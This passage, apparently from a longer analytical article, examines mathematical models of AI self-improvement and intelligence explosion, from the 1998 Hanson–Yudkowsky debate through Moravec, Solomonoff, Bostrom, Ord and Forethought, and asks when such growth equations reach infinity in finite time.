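"I think a more realistic model is" was not much of an argument, Hanson replied. The general form of the equation is y′ = a × e^(b(y + c)), and with some values of a, b and c, substantial growth could still take centuries. Let s stand for the speed of progress when y is 0, which combines a and c into a single number. The solution is then

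y = −(1/b) × ln(1 − s × b × t),

and the asymptote is at t = 1 ÷ (s × b). If technology starts out improving by 0.02 a year and b is 0.1, the asymptote is 1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 500 years away.

| Year | Level of technology | Speed of improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.025 |
| 250 | 6.9 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 16.1 | 0.1 |
| 490 | 39.1 | 1 |
| 499 | 62.1 | 10 |

After a century, technology has reached 2.2, compared with 2.0 if progress had stayed at its original speed. Few people would notice the difference. The form of the equation guarantees an asymptote, but the constants determine whether anyone now alive would see it. If s and b were both ten times as large, the asymptote would be only five years away.

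Yudkowsky gave up the equation within hours. He called it "just as worthless" as his older argument from the doubling of computer speeds, which Hanson had criticised the week before, and asked to return to the three rates. Hanson said he did not object to simple models, but Yudkowsky had not explained why his were better than equally simple models without explosive growth. Yudkowsky also argued that enough intelligence would lead to nanotechnology, which could turn the planet into a computer. Hanson answered that this was a claim about eventual consequences, and that the question was how fast they would come.

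### Easy improvements come first

Hanson's most important objection predates the equations. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), he described an engineer that works on making itself 1% smarter. If greater intelligence shortens the work, and each further 1% is no harder than the last, its intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. Suppose the first 1% takes a month. The next takes 1/1.01 of a month, the one after that 1/1.01², and the infinite series adds up to 101 months, or less than eight and a half years.

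But an engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so the later ones are harder. If each 1% improvement takes 1% more work than the one before, the engineer's extra intelligence exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. Every step then takes a month, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 70 months. If each step takes 2% more work, intelligence rises roughly in a straight line. Whether the model produces an explosion or steady growth therefore depends on a difference of one or two percentage points in how fast the work gets harder.

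Hanson thought past experience favoured the slower outcomes. Students get smarter as they learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of extra schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but the rise did not speed up.

He later gave a version for AI, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply of 27 September and welcomed as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". At each moment the AI has a list of ideas for optimizing itself, and each idea either fails or brings a 10% improvement. As the AI improves, it can carry out each idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it has to check more and more of them before it finds one that works, and those that do work take more effort.

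He agreed that an AI at a fixed level of intelligence would make gains easily at first and with more difficulty later. He thought the important question was whether the early gains would carry it to a new level, most likely by changing its architecture. He compared the AI to a person climbing a ladder. At each rung, the climber's arms grow longer, first quickly and then hardly at all. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, it hangs there until a human gives it a boost.

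Hanson replied that architecture was no different, since a programmer with a list of ideas for new architectures would also try the best ones first. Yudkowsky answered that the programmer's list is limited by the programmer's abilities, whereas a self-improving AI can write a new list each time its intelligence jumps, and that if it can't, it has reached a bottleneck. Hanson, who by then thought they were repeating themselves, granted that the AI could add to its list and rank the ideas again, but said that people could do the same in many other processes of growing intelligence, which had rarely grown faster than exponentially.

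Yudkowsky's reply shows that a list of ideas need not run out. But the rate of growth also depends on how good the new ideas are and how much work they take, and neither he nor Hanson had estimates of these for AI.

### Societies, cultures and single minds

Hanson had raised his other objections earlier in September. One was that growth is social. He said that the whole world economy improves together, and no one creature improves itself. Much of what makes people more capable than their distant ancestors comes from their social organisation.

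Yudkowsky replied that evolution improves humans ("A" being optimized by "B"), whereas a seed AI improves itself ("C" being optimized by "C"). He thought the trajectory would be very different even if people took control of their own genes.

Hanson answered that cultures already improve themselves, since they can choose to change what adults teach the young, which makes them "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people more intelligent, and that their intelligence had then increased culture and population but not itself. Whether this is true depends on what counts as intelligence. History contains little self-improvement if intelligence means what a brain can do without help, but a great deal if it also includes knowledge, training and tools, in which case Hanson's examples are relevant.

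Yudkowsky also argued that human progress is steady because society contains many levels of ability, so a genius eventually turns up to get past each obstacle. An AI's progress might not be steady, because an AI is more like a single person, though he admitted that this was not strictly true. He asked Hanson to imagine that all physicists were equally clever. None of them would discover Newton's theory of gravity until they had all become Newtons, and they would then remain Newtons for centuries until they all became Einsteins, so progress would come in bursts. This is a fair argument about an AI with one level of ability at a time, but it wouldn't apply to a varied population of AIs working with people.

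They disagreed about big wins too. Lenat, whose lesson from EURISKO Hanson had cited, thought researchers now had to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, and he tried to do this in his later project, Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Cyc proved his own point, because Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones. But Cyc could also have failed because AI needs a great deal of detailed knowledge and people are bad at writing it down by hand.

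Hanson thought AI researchers had found the big ideas early, and later ones had arrived less and less often. Some ideas had to wait for faster computers, and none had made AI programs ten times as productive on average. Yudkowsky largely agreed with this description of the past, but he did not agree that people had already found all the big ideas needed for human-level AI.

### Jumps in growth rates and jumps in level

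The breakthroughs Yudkowsky cited included the rise of the Cro-Magnons, agriculture and the printing press. Hanson objected that such breakthroughs raised growth rates rather than levels. In terms of y′ = f(y), this means that each breakthrough multiplied f, so y grew faster from its existing level.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted three periods of exponential growth to estimates of world production over the past two million years. Production doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry it was still doubling only about every 15 years, but Hanson thought the transition was incomplete and put the doubling time at 6.3 years. If another jump of similar size came, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

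That forecast is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because it is based on only three past jumps. One of them compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human population, which Hanson admitted are not directly comparable. But the forecast shows that he was not arguing for slow growth. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), which he announced in the same week as the last of these exchanges, he also found that growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more" if machines could replace human labour.

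It also narrows the gap between the two positions. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow a hundredfold in about three months, and many people would call that a jump in level. The two sides still disagreed about whether growth on that scale would spread across a whole economy or happen inside one AI, and whether it could happen even faster.

### How much of the argument was analogy

Hanson asked Yudkowsky which processes he would accept as relevant comparisons, and suggested evolution, scientific progress, the growth of cities and computer learning programs, among others. Yudkowsky replied, "None, of course", and called reasoning by analogy worthless, including analogies that supported his own side.

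He nevertheless used analogies in his own case for breakthroughs and bottlenecks, which drew on the Cro-Magnons, EURISKO and his impression of the history of AI. The physicists who all turn into Newtons are also an analogy. Hanson's examples of schools, factories, cultures and economies are no closer than these to a program that rewrites itself.

Each man had one argument that did not rest on analogy. Hanson pointed out that anyone who chooses sensibly, person or machine, will try the most promising improvements first, which is a reason for growth to slow down. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that rewrites its own code applies its intelligence to the source of that intelligence, which people mostly cannot do, and this is a reason for growth to speed up. Neither argument shows how large its effect is. To decide which effect was stronger, Hanson compared AI with past growth, and Yudkowsky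 relied on his design for the seed AI.

When Hanson asked for a concise statement of the theory, Yudkowsky stated the hypothesis in one sentence and said that the reasons for believing it were "accessible only through technical knowledge". Hanson replied that a technical argument would need precise meanings for "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining".

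## When an equation of self-improvement reaches infinity in finite time

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which functions f were realistic in y′ = f(y), but neither gave a general rule for which functions produce an asymptote. Mathematicians have had one since 1898, and it is easiest to understand from a family of equations that differ in a single number.

### The growth exponent

Let x be the level of whatever is improving, and suppose that its speed of improvement is

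dx/dt = x^p.

The number p is the growth exponent. A doubling of x multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p, so the speed doubles if p is 1, quadruples if p is 2 and rises by only 41% if p is 0.5. To solve the equation, rewrite it as x^(−p) dx = dt and add up both sides from the start, when x = 1. Unless p is exactly 1, the result is

x = (1 − (p − 1)t)^(−1/(p − 1)).

If p is below 1, x grows like a power of time, which is slower than any exponential. If p is 1, x grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the expression in the outer brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/(p − 1), so x goes to infinity at that time.

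| Growth exponent p | Solution | Year in which x reaches 1 million | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1,998 | none |
| 1 | e^t | 13.8 | none |
| 1.01 | (100/(100 − t))^100 | 12.9 | year 100 |
| 1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | 7.5 | year 10 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.999999 | year 1 |

An exponent of 1.01 is hard to tell apart from an exponent of 1. The two curves reach a million within a year of each other, although only the 1.01 curve has an asymptote, at year 100. By year 50, x on that curve has passed 10^30, so some physical limit would almost certainly have stopped the growth long before year 100.

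The dates also depend on how fast x grows at the start, which in the table is 100% a year. If it starts at 2% a year, everything takes 50 times as long, and the asymptote for p = 2 moves to year 50. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general formula for an AI's capability, I. If capability always improves at a speed of at least a × I^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than I(0)^(1 − p) ÷ (a(p − 1)), where I(0) is its starting level. If the speed is never more than a fixed multiple of I^p, with p at or below 1, there is no asymptote.

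### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same kind of equation into words: the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, noted in *Superintelligence 6*, her guide to this chapter, that the equation is true by definition. It therefore can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how optimization power and recalcitrance change. If optimization power grows like I^a and recalcitrance like I^b, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I^(a − b). Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence, so that a = 1. Its intelligence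 grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant (b = 0), reaches infinity in finite time if recalcitrance falls as a power of intelligence, however small the power (b < 0), and grows more slowly than an exponential if recalcitrance rises as a power of intelligence (b > 0).

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works out two of these cases. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential, which Benthall took to be Bostrom's intelligence explosion. When recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and he concluded that there would be no explosion. He thought recalcitrance might well rise because a system would make the easy improvements first, an objection Hanson had also raised in 1998. Benthall's mathematics is right, but he was wrong to say that Bostrom never mentioned rising recalcitrance. According to Grace's guide, Bostrom expected it for better diets,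 for drugs that improve thinking and eventually for emulations of human brains, but thought that recalcitrance for AI software was hard to judge and could be very low.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise sharply after the "crossover", the point beyond which a system does most of the work of improving itself. Grace used Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time. Work on the next improvement would therefore speed up by about a two-hundredth as much as the search engine did. Grace found Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff unconvincing, and particularly criticized his assumption that a high ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance before the crossover means either explosive growth or an imminent crossover.

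### Moravec's computers that do research

The roboticist Hans Moravec had included both human and machine effort in a model 15 years earlier. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he used W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and chose units that made every constant 1.

Moravec first assumed that V = exp(W), so each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He was thinking of independent innovations, such as an algorithm that needs half as much computation, a processor design that gets twice the computation from the same number of gates (the basic logic circuits), and a kind of circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these three make a computer eight times as useful.

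If people do all the research, and do it at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and computers speed up exponentially, as they had for decades. If computers do all of it, in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = exp(W). This is the equation that Yudkowsky had proposed and abandoned five months earlier, and it has an asymptote. Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixture in which people keep working steadily while computers gradually overtake them:

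dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1).

He set t = 0 at the asymptote, so all earlier times are negative. Long before the asymptote, the speed of computers grows almost exactly exponentially. When V = 1, computers do as much research as people, and the asymptote is only 0.69 units of time away, which is how long human researchers alone would take to double the speed of computers. If that doubling would take eighteen months, the timetable is as follows.

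| Research by computers, compared with research by people | Time left before the asymptote |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years |
| 10% | 5.2 years |
| the same amount | 18 months |
| ten times as much | 2.5 months |

On these assumptions, people would see little sign of feedback until the last few years before the singularity. But the timetable depends on V = exp(W), which Moravec called "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through more knowledge may take more computation.

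He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. The asymptote remained when he replaced W in the exponential with its square root, and even its fourth root. It disappeared only when he set V = W, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then tried V = W², assuming that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With human help, the equation is dW/dt = W² + 1. Its solution is W = tan(t), which starts at zero and reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

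The next table gives the time from W = 1 to the asymptote, in Moravec's units.

| Speed of computers | Computers do all the research | People also work at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| V = W² | 1 | 0.79 |
| V = W | no asymptote | no asymptote |

Steady human research makes the asymptote come sooner but doesn't affect whether there is one, because a fixed contribution from people makes hardly any difference once computers do most of the research.

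Moravec had expected no singularity between V = W and V = W². *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) reduces his model to a single equation, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n). The power of x is again the growth exponent, p = 1 + 1/n, and the asymptote is at t = n. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and Moravec was surprised that "merely setting it to 2 produced a singularity", but a smaller exponent is enough. As the exponent falls towards 1, the asymptote moves later, but it "never actually goes away" until the exponent is exactly 1.

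### Adding up the time

The general rule explains why so little is needed. According to León, Peralta and Villa-Morales (2014), in *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation*, the mathematician W. F. Osgood established it in 1898. If x improves at a speed of f(x), which must always be above zero, it reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

∫ dx/f(x), taken from the starting level to infinity,

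is finite. The value of the integral is the date of the asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the blow-up condition.

The rule follows because time equals distance divided by speed. To rise by a small amount dx, the quantity takes dx/f(x) of time, and the integral adds up these times over the whole climb. The total can be finite, even over infinitely many steps, if the speed rises quickly enough.

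The time x takes to climb from 1 to infinity is the sum of the times it takes for each doubling. If f(x) = x², the first doubling takes half a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the total is one year. If f(x) = x, every doubling takes 0.69 years, so the total is infinite. If f(x) = x^1.01, the first doubling also takes 0.69 years, but each later one is about 0.7% shorter than the one before. Any series of times that shrinks by a fixed percentage has a finite sum, which in this case is 100 years.

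The rule is also relevant to Hanson's question of why f should be strongly convex. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an asymptote doesn't require f to be convex everywhere. The integral covers every level, so faster progress at some levels can offset slow progress at others, provided progress never stops completely.

A simpler check is the percentage growth rate, f(x)/x. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) states that x has an asymptote only if f(x)/x rises without limit, and that x does have one if f(x) eventually grows at least as fast as x raised to some power above 1. The first condition holds for functions that grow smoothly, but not for every function. For example, if f equalled x² except for brief dips to x at ever higher values of x, the percentage growth rate would keep falling back to 100%, but the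 dips would add so little time that x would still have an asymptote.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Some functions have a percentage growth rate that rises without limit, but too slowly to produce an asymptote. The best-known example is x log x, where log is the natural logarithm. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first, the third about a third as long, and so on. The doubling times approach zero, but their total is still infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit.

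Moravec solved the version dx/dt = x(1 + log x), with x starting at 1. The solution is exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential, whose exponent itself grows exponentially. It reaches 5.6 after one year, 595 after two, 194 million after three and about 2 × 10^23 after four, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. When he squared the factor 1 + log x, the solution had an asymptote at year 1. He could instead multiply the original equation's right-hand side by further logarithms, each taken of the one before, and get even faster growth that still had no asymptote.

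Kurzweil thought this kind of growth was the most realistic. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he first assumed that the speed of computers is proportional to knowledge, and that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to that speed. Under these assumptions, knowledge grows exponentially. He then added computing resources that grow exponentially on their own, which made knowledge grow as a double exponential.

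Sandberg objected that Kurzweil gave no reason for resources to grow at a steady percentage rate. More knowledge should also make the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more computers. Sandberg thought any such feedback would lead to an asymptote. It does if resources grow as a power of knowledge, however small, but if they grow only as the logarithm of knowledge, then knowledge x grows at a rate proportional to x log x and there is no asymptote.

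Kurzweil gave a separate argument for the logarithm, based on the value of networks. He argued that if the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. If each of n users gets a benefit proportional to log n, the network's total value is proportional to n log n, not to n² as Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had claimed. Kurzweil therefore preferred to model knowledge with Moravec's equation for a double exponential, dW/dt = W + W log W.

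His other reason was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. This is a weak reason to prefer x log x, because a double exponential also exceeds any physical limit, and can do so sooner. Starting from 1, Kurzweil's preferred equation passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after 5.2 years. By then, a quantity with a growth exponent of 1.1 has reached only about 1,600, although it reaches infinity in year 10.

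In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord also finds x log x plausible in some circumstances. If there are x AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another, their combined contribution is proportional to x log x. But the range of functions between those that produce exponential growth and those that produce an asymptote is narrow, and Ord accepts that duplicated work or the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas could easily push growth out of it. He expects growth without an asymptote mainly for a different reason.

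### Improvement in rounds

All the equations so far assume that an improvement starts to contribute to the next one immediately. Ord argues that with AI there is a delay, because an AI has to design a successor, and someone has to build and test it, before the successor can do any research. These steps all add to the generation time, which is the length of one cycle of improvement.

If x starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = x², it reaches infinity after one year. Suppose an AI instead improves by the same rule in yearly rounds, adding the square of its current level each time, so that x becomes x + x².

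| End of year | Level | Growth during the year | Average doubling time during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 7-fold | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43-fold | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold | 1.1 months |

These numbers quickly become enormous, but they are always finite, because by any given date the AI has completed a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount. Shorter rounds don't change this. With monthly rounds that each add x²/12, the AI reaches 6.9 at the end of the first year instead of 2, but its level is still finite at every later date. A faster-growing f doesn't change this either. If the AI adds e^x in each round instead of x², its level grows as a tower of exponentials, with one more exponential each round, but it never reaches infinity.

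An asymptote is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter, and they must do so quickly enough. Ord proves that a quantity that improves in rounds has an asymptote if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

He calls the condition on gains the boundlessness condition and the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the ancient Greek philosopher who imagined a runner covering infinitely many stretches of a course.

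If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the level is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, the level never exceeds its starting value plus that total. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and the level exceeds every finite value before then.

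Suppose the rounds of improvement take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and each adds 1 to the level. The level passes every whole number before the end of the first year, even though the improvements never get larger. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of computers that speed up their own development also has an asymptote because each round takes half as long as the last.

Neither condition can compensate for a failure of the other. Ord gives two extreme examples. In one, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies the level x by 2^x. If x starts at 1, it is 2 after one year and has more than 600 digits before the end of March in the third year. But the rounds' durations add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n. Both conditions hold, so there is an asymptote, about 100 years away. But after 63 years, the gains add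 up to less than 100. People living through the growth without an asymptote would find it far more dramatic.

### Why doubling time is not enough

A doubling time that shrinks quickly towards zero doesn't guarantee an asymptote. In the later rounds of the table above, the average doubling time falls by nearly half every year, yet the yearly rounds never reach infinity in finite time. A continuous process would reach it if each doubling took about half as long as the one before, because infinitely many doublings would then fit into a finite time. In the fifth round, the doubling time averages 1.1 months only because the AI makes a single jump at the end of the year that is worth almost eleven doublings. It doesn't complete a doubling after 1.1 months and use the result to speed up the next.

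Doubling time can shrink because rounds get shorter or because the gain from each round gets larger. Ord's theorem shows that larger gains can make growth super-exponential, but only shorter rounds can produce an asymptote.

Another way to include the delay is to keep the equation continuous but make the speed of improvement depend on the level some time earlier. Ord notes that a fixed delay again prevents an asymptote. If the delay is a year, the speed during the first year depends only on levels from before the start, which are finite, so the level is still finite when the year ends. The same reasoning applies to every later year.

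This result requires every part of the feedback to take at least some minimum time. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies equations in which the speed depends on a weighted sum of all past levels, with weights that fade exponentially. In one example, the speed equals that sum raised to a power above 1, and the solution reaches infinity in finite time. This happens even if the average delay is a year, because a small part of the feedback arrives almost at once, and near the asymptote that part is enough to drive the solution to infinity.

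The average generation time can therefore be misleading when an AI improves in several ways at once. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades (inventing a new way to manufacture chips), months (improving how developers train a model) and seconds (rewriting the software that gives a model tools and instructions). If the fastest loops could continue indefinitely without the others, they might produce an asymptote. He thinks this is very unlikely, because these loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would soon run out of improvements. That seems right for software around a fixed model, but it is a judgement about AI and does not follow from his theorem.

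### A good fit that fails before the asymptote

Ord thinks generation times probably can't fall to zero, so he expects any real process to depart from an equation with an asymptote before reaching the asymptote. Like Sandberg, he thinks the equation could still be a good model until then, perhaps for only a short time but over a very large range of capabilities.

Suppose that an AI's first round of self-improvement takes a year, that each round is 10% shorter than the last, and that each raises the AI's level by 50%. The rounds add up to ten years, so the level reaches infinity at year 10. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The AI follows the original curve exactly for 24 rounds, or 9.2 years, while its level rises about 17,000-fold. After that, its level grows by 50% every month, which is extremely fast but only exponential. At year 10, when the original curve reaches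 infinity, the AI is at about 650,000 times its starting level.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might begin with exponential progress at the speed of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and growth would become super-exponential. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as the AI approached some limit. In this scenario, the equation with an asymptote describes only the super-exponential phase.

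This makes it hard to predict an asymptote from data. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the growth exponent by comparing the measured percentage change in the speed of improvement with the percentage change in capability. In the example above, their method would give an exponent of about 1.26, well above 1, for more than nine years. The asymptote still never arrives, because the exponent drops to 1 when the rounds stop getting shorter. This is consistent with their theorem, which requires the exponent to stay above 1 at every higher level of capability, and they also discuss physical limits that would prevent that.

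Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote. Rising growth rates do not by themselves imply one, since growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on never leads to an asymptote. He counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence of an asymptote, but would also want to know how the exponent has been changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

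## Computing power that improves itself

In the model on Yudkowsky's 1998 page, computing power hardly changes until an AI is intelligent enough to improve chips. An older argument depends only on computers getting faster, not on gains in intelligence or program efficiency. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also loosely applied the law to computer speed.

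Yudkowsky briefly set out the argument for what he called "recursive Moore's Law" on the Extropians list in November 1996. Each doubling of computer power takes researchers two years of work. If computers as able as those researchers take over, their first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one. He measured this work in "subjective" years, which count thinking rather than calendar time. The doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, which add up to 4, so computing power reaches infinity four years after computers match human researchers.

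If the computers get faster continuously instead of only at the end of each doubling, their speed has a growth exponent of 2 and the asymptote comes after 2.9 years. In the stepwise version, the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours and the twenty-first takes a minute, and the computers have to design, manufacture and install their replacements in that time.

### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already published a more careful version. His computers don't think faster. They get cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more and more of them. Let c be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, where 1 is the human community alone, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

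dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c.

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the yearly budget, R, can buy machines. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the price of computing every four years. If both c and x start at 1, the two equations combine into

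dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, its speed of growth is proportional to c², so there is an asymptote for any budget above zero. A budget of R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the human community in one year at the starting price, and puts the asymptote at about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth after 21. (Solomonoff's own figures are about a tenth of a year later.)

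He thought R = 0.1 was realistic because it meant spending $10 million a year when 10,000 human-level machines cost $100 million.

| Year | Size of the research community | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | 12 months |
| 10 | 12 | 4 months |
| 10.9 | about 100 | 2 weeks |

Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in these 11 years. But his equations reach hundredfold growth only about six weeks before the asymptote, so his forecast depends on the equations holding almost until the point where he expected them to fail.

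His forecast of hardware prices has been much more accurate. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain would cost $10 million in 1985, which implies about $10,000 in 2025. He added in an afterthought that the 1985 price might be three to ten times too low. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is Carlsmith's figure for the brain. The research group Epoch AI estimates the chip's 2025 price at $26,000. The newer GB300 gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar, so the same computing power costs about $11,000. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, so the close match is partly luck.

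The budget was much too small. According to Epoch's data, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. If all that money were spent on artificial computer scientists, Solomonoff's equations would put the asymptote about six weeks after the start, which is less time than it takes to manufacture an advanced chip.

### Researchers per doubling

Both versions assume that each doubling takes a fixed amount of research, so twice as much research per year would halve the doubling time. When Yudkowsky first posted the argument, Hanson replied that it needed more support. In September 1998, Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved. As far as he knew, progress had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware either, but he asked whether anyone had figures.

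The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, that keeping chip density doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Hanson was right that Yudkowsky's premise is false, because it implies that 18 times as many researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

The model still reaches an asymptote if each doubling of speed takes more work than the last, provided the work grows less than twofold each time. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on an earlier version of the study counts about 25 doublings since the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise in research over 25 doublings means that each took roughly 12% more research than the one before. If the researchers are computers that double in speed each time, 12% more work takes 44% less time. The doublings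 then take 2, 1.12, 0.63, 0.35 years and so on, and the asymptote moves from 4 years to 4.6. If the work grew 1.9-fold each time, the asymptote would come after 40 years.

The comment in *Must-Read* also questions whether the extra researchers should be surprising, since chips were by then some 32 million times as dense. Whether ideas are "getting harder to find" depends on whether we should expect steady exponential growth by default, but the feedback loop depends on how fast the work gets harder compared with how fast the researchers improve. In the past the researchers were people, whose thinking did not speed up as chips improved.

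### Designers who already had computers

In a longer version of the argument, Yudkowsky had credited past progress to "constant, unenhanced minds". Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, objected that chip designers already used computers to lay out and simulate circuits, so each faster chip helped to design the next. He could see why this loop would be exponential but not why it would be explosive. William Kitchen had made the same point in 1996. He expected intelligent machines to perhaps shorten the doubling time but leave it constant.

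This objection also affects the calculation from Bloom and colleagues' figure. If today's chip researchers have far better tools than those of the 1970s, the effective amount of research per doubling has risen more than 18-fold, and each doubling has been more than 12% harder than the last. But to cancel the acceleration entirely, the effective amount of research per doubling would have had to rise over 30 million-fold, about as much as density did. Better tools would then have to make each researcher nearly two million times as productive. They may have done that for checking circuits for errors, which nobody could do by hand for a modern chip, but they can't have done it for the whole job, because engineers still spend much of their time on work that computers can't do for them.

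Those remaining tasks limited the old loop, because someone still had to decide what to simulate, however fast the simulations got. We can therefore learn little from Sullivan's loop about one in which AI does all the work.

Yudkowsky answered that the scenario was an illustration and not a technical argument, since nothing justified an endless series of doublings or an AI with exactly human abilities. But he defended it as a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. Hanson replied that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, and so might not be a lower bound. Hanson was right about this, since the scenario also left out the factory.

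### Better chips and more chips

Computing power can grow because each chip gets better or because there are more chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought treat these as two feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make the chips. They estimate how likely each loop is to keep accelerating once AI does all the work, and compare both with a loop that improves only software.

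| Loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | – |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

Here, r is the number of times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The estimate for software is around 1. The estimate for chip technology starts from a historical value of about 5, which counts everything that goes into hardware research. Bloom and colleagues' figure implies a similar value of about 6, since chip density doubled 25 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings.

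They then adjusted r for several factors. Human thinking is perhaps 60% of the input to hardware research, which reduces r to about 3. Better chips can run more AI researchers and also train more capable ones, which might double r to 6. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, which brings r down to perhaps 4. Finally, they lowered r again by an unstated amount because some experts think today's chip technology is close to fundamental limits, but still thought it would probably stay comfortably above 1.

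The probability is only 65%, even though an r of 4 is far above the threshold, because r measures past returns, and a technology that had excellent returns until recently can still be near its limits. The production loop may have a much lower r, but it gets a higher probability because it needs fewer discoveries. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already makes r about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials would lower r, though in the past better methods have more than made up for scarcity. The argument assumes robots that can build a chip factory without people.

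Acceleration can also be slow. If r for chip production is 1.1 and the total input takes three years to double at first, each further doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and the tenth still takes 19 months. If r is 4, each doubling takes an eighth as long as the one before.

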